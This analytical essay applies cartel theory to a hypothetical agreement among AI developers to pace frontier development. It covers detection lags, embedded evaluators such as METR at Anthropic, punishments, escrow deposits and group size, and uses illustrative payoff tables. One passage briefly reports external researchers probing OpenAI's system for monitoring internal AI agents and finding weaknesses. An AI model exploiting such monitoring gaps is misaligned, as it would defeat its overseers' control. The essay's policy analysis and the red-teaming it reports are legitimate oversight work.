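Firms often have to infer cheating from its effects, which can have innocent causes. Edward Green and Robert Porter worked out what a cartel can do about this in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Their model works as follows:

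1. Each firm secretly decides how much to produce.
2. All the firms then see the market price. A low price may mean that somebody produced too much, or only that demand was weak, and nobody can tell which.
3. While the price stays above an agreed trigger, every firm continues to restrict its output.
4. When the price falls below the trigger, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output.

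In equilibrium no firm cheats, because extra output makes a price war more likely. Every price war therefore follows from weak demand, and the firms know this. They have to fight the price war anyway, because if they excused a low price on the grounds that nobody had cheated, producing too much would carry no penalty and they would all do it.

The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how much developers can lose from false alarms. Two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race, and a developer that races alone gets 4. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.9 and can't see each other's work but can see a public warning sign, such as a surprising jump in capabilities. The sign appears 60% of the time if one of them has raced, and sometimes when neither has. After each warning, both race for a fixed number of periods.

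| Chance of a false alarm per period | Shortest race that deters cheating | Share of time spent racing | Average payoff, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 period | 0% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 2 periods | 17% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 5 periods | 60% | 1.9 |
| 40% | No length is enough | 100% | 1.0 |

In the second and third rows, the developers lose part of the benefit of their agreement although neither ever breaks it. Better information would help them even if both were honest.

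### The railroad cartel

Porter tested the theory on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that carried freight, mostly grain, from Chicago to the East Coast. It operated openly because Congress had not yet passed the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The committee gave each railroad a share of the traffic and circulated weekly shipping figures. A railroad whose share fell could not be sure whether it had been unlucky or a rival had offered secret discounts.

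In *A Study of Cartel Stability* (1983), Porter analysed weekly data on railroad grain shipments from 1880 to 1886. He found that changes in demand and costs could not explain the price movements, which fitted a cartel that switched between cooperation and price wars. When the railroads cooperated, they charged about 66% more and carried about a third less grain, so their revenue was roughly 11% higher.

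It is harder to tell whether the price wars were false alarms. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994), Glenn Ellison reanalysed the data and found more support for Green and Porter's theory than for Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of price wars during booms, but also some signs of real secret discounts. Either way, weekly figures on every member's traffic did not prevent price wars, and AI developers have no comparable figures.

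### What AI developers can see of one another

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that competitors learn about each other's work mainly through public documents, because sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at AI companies read their rivals' papers and risk reports, but Cotra found that these rarely give enough detail to be as useful as they could be.

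Rivals can also watch for outward signs of a breach, all of which can mislead in both directions.

| Signal | Why a restrained developer may look guilty | Why a breach may go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | It can release a model that it finished before it slowed down | A developer can use its best model internally and release nothing |
| Benchmark scores | Tuning a model to a test raises its score without much general progress | A developer can keep the scores of internal models to itself |
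| Chip purchases and power use | Serving more customers takes more of both | Moving chips from customers to research changes neither |
| Hiring | New staff may work on safety or sales | AI systems can do work that would have required new researchers |

Data on chips and power are likely to cause false alarms while demand is growing quickly. The other signals probably miss real breaches more often than they raise false alarms, because the most important evidence stays inside the company: its unreleased models, its improved algorithms and the research its AI systems do.

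Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with a model called Mythos. When the internal models are included, the estimated rate of progress is about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

A company's own statements can also give rivals the wrong impression. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two, which a rival trying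 to judge Anthropic's speed would have wanted to know.

### What a delay is worth to the defector

Fudenberg and Koh added a delay to their September model of two firms that can pace themselves or race. A firm now sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a time L after developing it. While one firm races at full speed, the other still advances at the safe speed g, measured as a fraction of full speed. By the time the second firm notices, it is behind by

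L(1 − g).

Once the compliant firm detects the breach, it can race too, but both firms then move at the same top speed, so the gap never closes. If detection takes six months and the safe speed is half the maximum, the defector gains a lasting lead equal to three months of progress at full speed. In an ordinary price cartel, by contrast, a cheat's advantage usually ends soon after the others discover it.

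How long a detection lag an agreement can survive depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, pacing fails however short the lag is. If the danger is moderate, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag, L*, at which secretly racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any lag, because a defector would be building its lead in a race that is likely to ruin it.

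The table applies their formula to invented numbers. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at a rate of 80% a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 40% a year. The safe speed is half the maximum, and both firms discount the future at 65% a year, the rate used earlier for firms that expect about two more years of rivalry. The yearly chance of disaster is constant while the firms are ahead of safety.

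| Yearly hazard when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | None |
| 22% | About 3 months |
| 25% | About 7 months |
| 30% | About 17 months |
| 40% or more | Any |

Small differences in the danger change the safe lag so much that nobody could calculate it for real developers. Still, in the middle rows, an agreement that would fail with a one-year lag could hold with a three-month one.

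A delay in detection also matters more when progress is faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. If that is right, six months of hidden work now produces about as much progress as a year did then.

### Auditors for cartels

Some price cartels hired an outsider to monitor members' sales. The main European producers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in making plastics and rubber, ran a cartel from 1971 to 1999. The Zurich consultancy AC-Treuhand took over the monitoring from a predecessor. According to the European Commission's 2003 decision, AC-Treuhand collected the members' sales figures and calculated how far each had strayed from its agreed market share. It also kept incriminating documents at its offices and reimbursed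 travel expenses so that the meetings would leave no trace in company accounts. The Commission fined the firm a symbolic €1,000.

Other cartels relied on members to report their own sales. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied this practice in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), drawing on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins. Members compared their reported sales with their quotas, and those over quota compensated those under it, for instance by buying product from them. A firm that secretly cut its price to win customers would have to hand over some of the proceeds, so it had less reason to cheat.

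A cartel member could avoid paying by understating its sales. In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, members report truthfully because lower reported sales make a price war more likely, and the expected loss from a price war exceeds what they would save. Honest reporting therefore depends on the threat of punishment, just as keeping to the agreed price does.

These cartels could measure compliance in tonnes. AI developers have no such unit for progress, so outside auditing is much harder. METR had extensive internal data from Anthropic, but it would not have been surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, so the uncertainty is larger than the difference between a developer at full speed and one at half speed.

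Developers could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing on things that an auditor can date or count. For example, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for certain research, and an evaluator could check this by comparing the date training ended with records of the model's use. Developers would still have to agree on what counts as a new model, because a company could keep improving an old one in small steps.

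### What embedded evaluators can see

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step toward making any pacing commitment verifiable. His own company, Anthropic, has so far made the most progress with them. In October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The update also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that Anthropic was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

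METR's study of Anthropic's speed shows what this kind of access can provide. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. The researchers saw data on training methods, computing power and the benchmark scores of internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Rivals trying to detect a breach would want much the same information.

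Evaluators have had less access elsewhere. At OpenAI, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, METR reported in October. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed in November. In METR's pilot earlier in the year, Google, Meta and the two other participants gave METR access to their best internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR's list of publications up to early November includes no assessment inside Musk's company.

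Outside reviewers have caught problems that rivals would have missed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish that.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a pacing agreement depended on such a threshold, someone other than the developer would have to be able to point out that it may have been crossed.

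### What evaluators could miss

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

The objection about independence is partly right. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges pointed out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, not for money. It took no payment for its study apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

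METR acknowledged in its pilot report that this dependence affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An auditor for a pacing agreement would have to make those comparisons, as AC-Treuhand did when it measured each cartel member against its quota.

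The objection about staffing is stronger. Anthropic had roughly 5,600 employees in July, judging by the share that signed the pacing statement, so METR's six evaluators amount to about one for every 900 employees. They can check particular claims but can't follow everything the company does. They could also miss work that the company kept off the systems they can see, such as a training run on computers rented by a partner. Public signals would help, since evaluators could compare the chips a developer is known to have bought with those in its internal records.

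Developers can also withdraw access. In the pilot, a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told anyone. This would be a serious flaw in a pacing agreement, because a company about to break the agreement could leave without anyone being told. An agreement could require evaluators to announce any loss of access, so that expelling them would itself be a warning sign. A legal requirement, such as the one Amodei has proposed, could remove the company's choice.

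### Secrecy between rivals

The evidence that would best reveal a breach is often also the most useful to rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason may well be sincere, since if one company's training methods became public, others could copy them and advance faster, which would defeat the purpose of pacing.

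Evaluators now have more freedom to publish their conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered part of the August report under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether, though Anthropic removed nothing. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may disclose that it has done so and whether important findings depended on what was removed.

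For a pacing agreement, evaluators might need to publish only whether each developer had kept its promise. Rivals could then detect a breach without learning how anyone trains models. But they would have to trust the evaluator, and Cotra thinks outsiders can't judge an evaluator that publishes conclusions without evidence. She also argues that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. A verdict on whether a company had waited 14 days would be easier to trust than one on whether it had taken adequate care.

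An evaluator that works inside several companies could also leak one company's secrets to another or to outsiders. Attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards (METR, 2026).

The speed of detection also matters. METR published its study of Anthropic twelve weeks after starting it. That is within the limit of about four months estimated earlier for an agreement among five price-setting firms, but only if a breach began around the time the study did. Continuous access should shorten the delay, provided evaluators can report a breach immediately, without first finishing a long study and negotiating its redactions.

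Evaluators would also need someone to report to. At present, they report to the company and release a redacted version to the public, so rivals learn only what the public learns. Antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share privately, but a government could receive the full evidence without passing it on. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report on Anthropic, by subpoena if necessary.

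## What punishments are available and whether they are credible

Detecting a breach protects an agreement only if the offender then loses more than it gained. The threat of punishment must also be credible, meaning that after a breach, the punishers do better by carrying it out than by doing nothing.

### Three designs

The earlier formulas for patience assume James Friedman's punishment, in which developers respond to a breach by returning to competition permanently. No developer can gain by holding back alone while the others race, so none has a reason to abandon the punishment on its own.

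In passages that *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005) reprints, the economist Dilip Abreu argued that the limits of collusion depend mainly on how severely firms can credibly punish one another. In his stick-and-carrot design, all the firms go through a short, severe punishment together and then return to the agreement. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) extended the idea to a plan with one punishment for each player, in which a player that refuses to help punish another becomes the next target. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) restates his condition for such a plan to hold: at every point, including during a punishment, a player must gain no more by deviating than it would lose from the punishment that follows.

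MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a lecture chapter on cartels, compares the first two designs for firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose two firms have no production costs and a joint profit of 100. Each earns 50 by keeping the agreement, 56 by cheating for one period and 44 under ordinary competition. If cheating brings back competition permanently, the cheating firm gains 6 once and loses about 6 in every later period, which gives the minimum discount factor of 0.53 found earlier. Under the stick and carrot, each firm spends one period producing enough to push the price to zero by itself, and then both return to cooperation. The cheating firm loses 50 in that period, so a discount factor of 0.125 is enough. Neither firm can avoid this loss by cutting its output, because the other's output alone keeps the price at zero, and refusing would only delay the return to cooperation.

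AI developers in the earlier prisoner's dilemma have no punishment of this kind available. A developer that races gets at least 1 whatever its rival does, so the harshest punishment its rival can impose is to race too.

The third design is repayment, in which the offender holds back for a while and lets the victim race. In the table, A has just raced while B held back, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. If they resumed restraint without repayment, each would get 30 from then on.

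| Punishment | Lowest discount factor that deters a breach | Value to A from then on | Value to B from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race forever | 0.33 | 10 | 10 |
| Both race for one period, then hold back | 0.50 | 28 | 28 |
| A holds back for one period while B races, then both hold back | 0.33 | 27 | 31 |

Repayment deters a breach as well as an endless race does, and it reduces the two developers' combined payoff by 2 instead of 40. A accepts repayment because racing again would earn it 1 immediately but restart the punishment, leaving it with 25.3 instead of 27. However, B does better by punishing A than by forgiving it, so B has a reason to accuse A falsely. Someone other than B should therefore decide whether A is guilty.

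### Why the victim may forgive

If A breaches the agreement, an endless race would leave A and B with 10 each, while returning to restraint would give them 30 each. A can apologise and suggest returning to restraint, and B gains by agreeing. If A foresees this, the threat of an endless race doesn't deter it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection to any punishment that hurts the innocent along with the guilty. They called a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if it never reaches a point where all the players would rather switch to another part of it. Both kinds of mutual race in the table fail this test, because A and B would both rather return to holding back immediately. Repayment passes it, because B would lose 1 by forgiving A.

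*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) shows that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation if the punisher profits from the punishment, which disproved a 1983 conjecture by Farrell that no cooperation could. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) describes arrangements in which the offender immediately pays the other player a fine, so that neither goes through a period of conflict.

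Renegotiation is a bigger obstacle when firms compete on price than when they compete on quantity. Farrell and Maskin found that two patient firms competing on price can share the full cartel profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it, compared with 11% for firms competing on quantity. The punishment has to push the offender below its agreed share without making the victim worse off, which is hard when that share is already small and the offender can always undercut its rival. In *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions.

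Farrell and Maskin doubted that their test suited groups of three or more, because some members could make a separate deal. Among five AI developers, for example, one that broke the agreement might offer two rivals a share of its new technology if they didn't help punish it.

Economists also disagree about how much renegotiation matters. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* notes that different definitions of a credible plan have led to contrasting results. Forgiveness is probably harder in practice than in these models, where a breach reveals nothing new about the offender. Real developers might conclude that a company that cheated once will cheat again, and race because they no longer trust it.

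### When the punishment is a race

The natural response to a developer that breaks a pacing agreement is to stop pacing too, but that brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce, for the public as well as the developers. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with moderate danger, two evenly matched firms that had started racing as a punishment could each gain 16% by calling it off, so they would have a reason to renegotiate. If the danger is high enough, the leader would gain by slowing down on its own, so an endless race isn't a credible threat even without renegotiation, though pacing doesn't need the threat in that case.

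Racing may also come too late to close a lead the offender built in secret. At the growth rates used in the earlier example of hidden progress, a lead equal to three months of full-speed work raises the offender's profit by about 11% and lowers its rival's by about 18%, compared with a level race.

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy offers a better response, which lets rivals erase the offender's lead. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up. The leader may advance to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, but then pauses until either its rival or safety catches up. If the offender stopped at once, its rivals could close a three-month gap in three months at full speed, or in six months at half speed, without pushing the frontier further. The offender's existing models would still be dangerous in the meantime, and rivals rushing to catch up might have accidents of their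 own.

The offender has to cooperate with this punishment, and will only if returning to the agreement is worth more than keeping its lead. A company that expects to win the market permanently would refuse.

Developers could also punish an offender by cutting the prices of their existing models, which requires no new training. But a price war would hurt every company that sells AI models, and Anthropic could be among the first to want it to end because of its enormous fixed commitments.

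### Who could put pressure on an offender

Rivals, suppliers, customers and governments can put pressure on a developer in other ways, some of which hurt the offender far more than anyone else.

| Punishment | Who can impose it | Who else it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting the offender's staff | Other developers | Almost nobody, and the recruiter gains |
| Refusing computing power or chips | Cloud companies and chip makers | The supplier, which loses a huge customer |
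| Ending information sharing | Other developers | Developers that relied on the offender's information |
| Taking business elsewhere | Companies and governments that buy AI | Customers that give up a better model |
| Fines, bans and lost contracts | Governments | Users, if a ban removes the product |
| Publicity | Evaluators, employees and rivals | Every developer, if the public blames the industry |
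| A price war | Other developers | Every seller of AI models |
| Resuming the race | Other developers | Everyone |

**Computing power.** Cutting off an offender's computing power would be the most direct punishment, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without enough chips. But suppliers have little reason to do this. One that cut off Anthropic, for example, would lose its share of the company's huge spending commitments. The threat would also be weaker against Google, which designs its own chips, than against Anthropic, which rents computing power from Google and other suppliers.

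Cloud companies sometimes withdraw services. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. That customer was tiny compared with a frontier developer. A threat to withdraw services might be more credible if developers signed contracts in advance that required their suppliers to suspend large training runs when an evaluator found a breach. The supplier would keep some revenue because the offender could still serve its customers. Every major supplier would have to take part, and antitrust law may restrict such joint refusals.

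Developers can stop sharing information with an offender or refuse to sell it their models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but offered to keep access open for safety evaluations. The episode shows that a developer will punish another when it has little to lose by doing so. But the punishment was mild, because OpenAI had capable models of its own.

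Hiring away an offender's researchers is a more credible punishment, because the rival that hires them benefits. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and to OpenAI's employees. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. But they were acting to defend their chief executive, not to enforce a safety rule, and staff who approve of moving fast would not leave an offender for doing so. A rival that did hire an offender's staff would also have to keep them off capabilities work or risk breaking the agreement itself.

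Publicity is an easy punishment to impose, and one person can do it without anyone else's consent. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives" a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. It is unclear whether this influenced Amodei. Because Coxon accused both companies, neither had much to gain by being more careful than the other. An evaluator's report that one named developer had broken its promise would punish more precisely.

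Customers care more about security than about pace, so they might leave a developer whose agents endangered their data, but probably not one that only gave them a better model too soon.

Governments can impose penalties that no company would find it profitable to impose. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. Governments can also overrule suppliers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted advanced chip sales to China that American companies wanted to make. A government can bear the losses from punishing better than the developers' other possible allies can, but it first needs a law to enforce, such as the one Amodei has proposed.

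In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the United States and China could deter each other by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite this proposal as one way to sustain cooperation between the two countries. Companies can't use this threat because sabotage is a crime, and a company that carried it out would face prosecution and probably lose more than the rival it was punishing. A cyberattack on a rival would also be the kind of harm that pacing is supposed to prevent.

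### Money posted in advance

Developers could avoid some of these problems by depositing money before anyone has broken the agreement. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli et al., 2026) studies games with a known last period, in which cooperation normally unravels from the end. In its design, each player deposits a sum with a neutral intermediary in every period. The intermediary returns the money when the game ends but keeps the deposits of the first player to break the agreement. Deposits are voluntary, but a missed payment counts as a breach.

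In the last month of the twelve-month agreement described earlier, A gains 1 by racing, but it holds back if racing would forfeit a deposit of slightly more than 1. B's deposit has the same effect on B, so both can expect restraint in month twelve. If A raced in month eleven, it would now lose that last month of mutual restraint as well as its deposit, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month.

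Salizzoni and colleagues proved that, to sustain full cooperation, a deposit must be at least as large as the gain from cheating in the last period, however patient the players are and however long the game lasts. For most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas they tested, deposits made cooperation possible in games of only two or three periods. Deposits didn't help players who would be too impatient to cooperate even in an endless game.

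The deposits can be this small because a race still punishes anyone who cheats early. Larger deposits can partly replace that threat. In an example with eight players and ten periods, Salizzoni and colleagues let some players continue to cooperate after a breach. The offender then benefits from their restraint, so it must have more money at stake. In the twelve-month agreement, if B never retaliated, A could gain 1 a month for the whole year, so its deposit would have to be at least 12. Larger deposits are attractive for AI because developers could deposit more in advance to avoid having to race.

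### An escrow among AI developers

Suppose the frontier developers agreed to a six-month pause and each placed money in escrow with an independent bank or trustee. The pause would cost Anthropic about $4 billion on the earlier estimate, so Anthropic would save at least that much by breaking the agreement at the start. If evaluators had only a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to be at least $8 billion to deter cheating. The deposit would have to be larger if cheating also won customers from restrained rivals or offered a chance of a lasting lead. A 1% chance of doubling a company worth $1.5 trillion would add $15 billion to the gain from cheating and $30 billion to the required deposit.

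Anthropic could probably find $8 billion after its share sale. The same sum would be about two months of OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026. At 15% annual interest, tying up $8 billion for six months costs about $600 million, less whatever the money earns in escrow. A promise to wait 14 days would need a much smaller deposit than a six-month pause, if a short breach could not produce a lasting lead.

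The harder problem is deciding who would judge whether a developer had broken its promise. Salizzoni and colleagues assume that the intermediary sees everything the players do, and they acknowledge that their design still requires commitment, but from the intermediary instead of the players. Embedded evaluators could report breaches to the trustee, but they can't yet measure a developer's speed precisely. If evaluators wrongly found a breach 5% of the time, an honest developer with $8 billion in escrow would expect to lose $400 million. Deposits therefore suit promises that are easy to check, such as a fixed wait.

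The developers would also have to decide who gets a forfeited deposit. If the money goes to the other developers, they have little reason to forgive the offender but a strong reason to accuse an innocent company. If it goes to a fund for safety research, they gain nothing from a false accusation, but they might all agree to ask the trustee to return the deposit. The second arrangement is probably safer, as long as the trustee has no power to do so.

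The timing of deposits involves a similar choice. Late deposits are cheaper because they tie up money for less time, but a developer that leaves early forfeits little. Salizzoni and colleagues recommend early deposits where withdrawal is the main danger, as it would be here. Developers could combine a large first payment with smaller monthly ones, and could then treat a missed payment as a warning that a company might be about to leave.

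## Why more developers make defection likelier

Deposits and punishments have to deter every member of an agreement, because one developer that races can undo much of what the others achieve by waiting. Economists have long believed that deterring every member gets harder as the number of firms grows. Reinhard Selten's *A simple model of imperfect competition* (1973) put the dividing line between a small group and a large one at five firms, which is also the number of American frontier developers.

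### Why four are few and six are many

Selten's model uses the market described earlier in which identical firms compete on quantity. The game has three stages:

1. Each firm decides whether to join cartel talks, without knowing what the others have decided.
2. Each firm in the talks proposes output limits for a group that includes itself. The limits become binding if every firm in the group proposes the same ones.
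3. All the firms learn the result and choose their output. Cartel members can't exceed their limits, while outsiders produce as much as they like.

Nobody can break the agreement, so a firm can take advantage of a cartel only by staying out. The table lists the profits, with joint profit set at 100 when every firm joins.

| Number of firms | Each firm's profit if all join | Profit of a firm that stays out alone | Each firm's profit with no cartel | Chance that a cartel forms |
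|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 16 | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 11 | 22% |
| 6 | 17 | 25 | 8 | 1% |

When one firm stays out, the remaining members do best by producing the same total output as the full cartel, regardless of their number. The outsider therefore always earns 25, while each member's share of the full cartel's profit shrinks as the number of firms grows. With four firms, joining is never worse than staying out, and it is better if only two of the others join. With five, a firm earns more as the only outsider than as a member of the full cartel.

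The last column assumes that identical firms behave alike. With five firms, each then joins the talks with a probability of about 53%, and a cartel forms only if at least four join.

The exact dividing line depends on the assumptions of straight-line demand and identical firms, so it would be a coincidence if it also fell at five for AI developers. But the reason for it applies more widely. Each member's share of an agreement's benefits shrinks as the group grows, while the benefit of being the only outsider may not. Reliable enforcement doesn't solve this problem if developers can choose whether to sign, but a law that covers all of them would.

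### How numbers matter when firms can cheat

Most agreements between rivals can be broken, and the number of rivals then matters in several more ways. The table gives a rough measure of each, using invented probabilities in the last two rows.

| | 2 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's share of the joint profit | 50% | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Profit from undercutting everyone, as a multiple of that share | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
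| Pairs of firms that have to watch each other | 1 | 6 | 10 | 45 |
| Chance that at least one firm is reckless, if each has a 10% chance | 19% | 34% | 41% | 65% |
| Chance that all accept a proposal, if each has an 80% chance of accepting | 64% | 41% | 33% | 11% |

The effects in the first two rows are why the earlier formulas require more patience from larger groups. They matter most when a defector can quickly take its rivals' customers, which a shortage of chips would make harder. Larger groups also compete harder once an agreement collapses, which makes the punishment for defecting more severe. The formulas already account for this, and the required patience still rises as the group grows.

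The number of pairs is probably the least important of the five reasons. If each of five developers had to inspect the other four, they would need 20 inspections, but a shared evaluator would need only five. False alarms are a bigger concern. If an evaluator wrongly accuses each honest developer 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 10% with two honest developers and 23% with five. False accusations would do great damage if each one started a general race, but much less if only the accused developer were penalized.

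The chance of including a reckless firm matters more in AI than in most industries because the least restrained developer may determine the danger for everyone. An unusually optimistic firm can also cause trouble, even if it isn't reckless. If developers' estimates of the yearly risk from racing are spread evenly between 0 and 60%, the lowest estimate will average 20% in a group of two and 10% in a group of five, even though developers in the larger group are no more optimistic on average.

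In Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent stopping, adding firms does not by itself make defection likelier, provided everyone sees each stop immediately. Once the danger is high enough, the last firm still developing will stop. The second-to-last firm expects this and stops too, and the same reasoning extends back through any number of firms. This reasoning fails if one firm might never stop, and a larger group is more likely to include such a firm.

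Bargaining also gets much harder as the number of firms grows, at least when all of them have to agree. The 80% figure assumes that firms decide independently about a single proposal, whereas real firms can revise their offers. But they have to revise them again whenever conditions change, which in AI happens every few months.

### Experiments with groups of sellers

In laboratory experiments where sellers can't make binding agreements, collusion breaks down with fewer sellers than in Selten's model. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones in which two, three, four or five people played firms choosing how much to produce. Pairs sometimes held back output to raise the price. Groups of three tended to produce what firms would if each maximized its own profit given the others' output. Groups of four or five never colluded,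 and some produced so much that the price came close to the competitive level.

*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), a meta-analysis, supports the general pattern. It combined existing experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four. Earlier research had not established a difference between three and four.

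Small groups can learn to collude with experience. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2015) had groups of two and three play for 1,200 periods. The groups competed very hard for the first 25 to 50 periods, as players in shorter experiments had done, but slowly became more collusive. AI developers won't have that many generations of models in which to learn restraint.

It is less clear why larger groups do worse. They may find it harder to coordinate, or each member may have more to gain by cheating. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* separated the two explanations by keeping the incentives the same as the group grew. Group size then had no direct effect on average output or profit, so the earlier results seem to be explained by the changing incentives, or by how noticeable they were to players.

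This is fairly good news for a group of five developers, since they can change their incentives, for example with deposits, more easily than their number. They can also talk to each other, which the sellers in most of these experiments couldn't do. Fonseca and Normann (2012) found in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* that talking raised profits at every group size they tested.

### When one low choice spoils the result

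A larger group can also ruin cooperation when nobody has anything to gain by cheating. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which each player repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7. Players earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but paid a cost that rose with their own number. Each player earned $1.30 in a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

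Most pairs that stayed together reached the best outcome and remained there, while groups of 14 to 16 soon fell to the worst. Everyone in the large groups would have been better off if all had chosen 7, and no one could then have gained by choosing another number. But choosing 7 made sense only for a player who was confident that none of the others would choose a low number.

If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile only when there is at least a 50% chance that they all choose 7. A player in a pair therefore needs to be 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. In a group of five, the player needs to be 84% confident in each of the others, and in a group of 15, about 95%.

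A pause resembles this game under the weakest-link rule described earlier. Later experiments with different payoffs and rules have had mixed results, so failure isn't inevitable even in large groups. Evaluators could give developers much of the confidence they lack in one another by confirming that each had stopped.

### What real cartels add

Real cartels do better than the experiments suggest. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed in less than a year and others survived for decades.

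Cheating broke up some of these cartels, but new competitors and changing conditions were bigger problems. When demand or costs changed, members had to agree on new terms, and price wars often grew out of those negotiations. In their later study of 81 international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that a cartel was significantly less likely to break up if its members had planned how to compensate each other when demand varied. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse, perhaps because they were already in trouble. This suggests that an agreement among AI developers should include rules for updating its limits when a new kind of model appears, so that five companies don't have to renegotiate under pressure.

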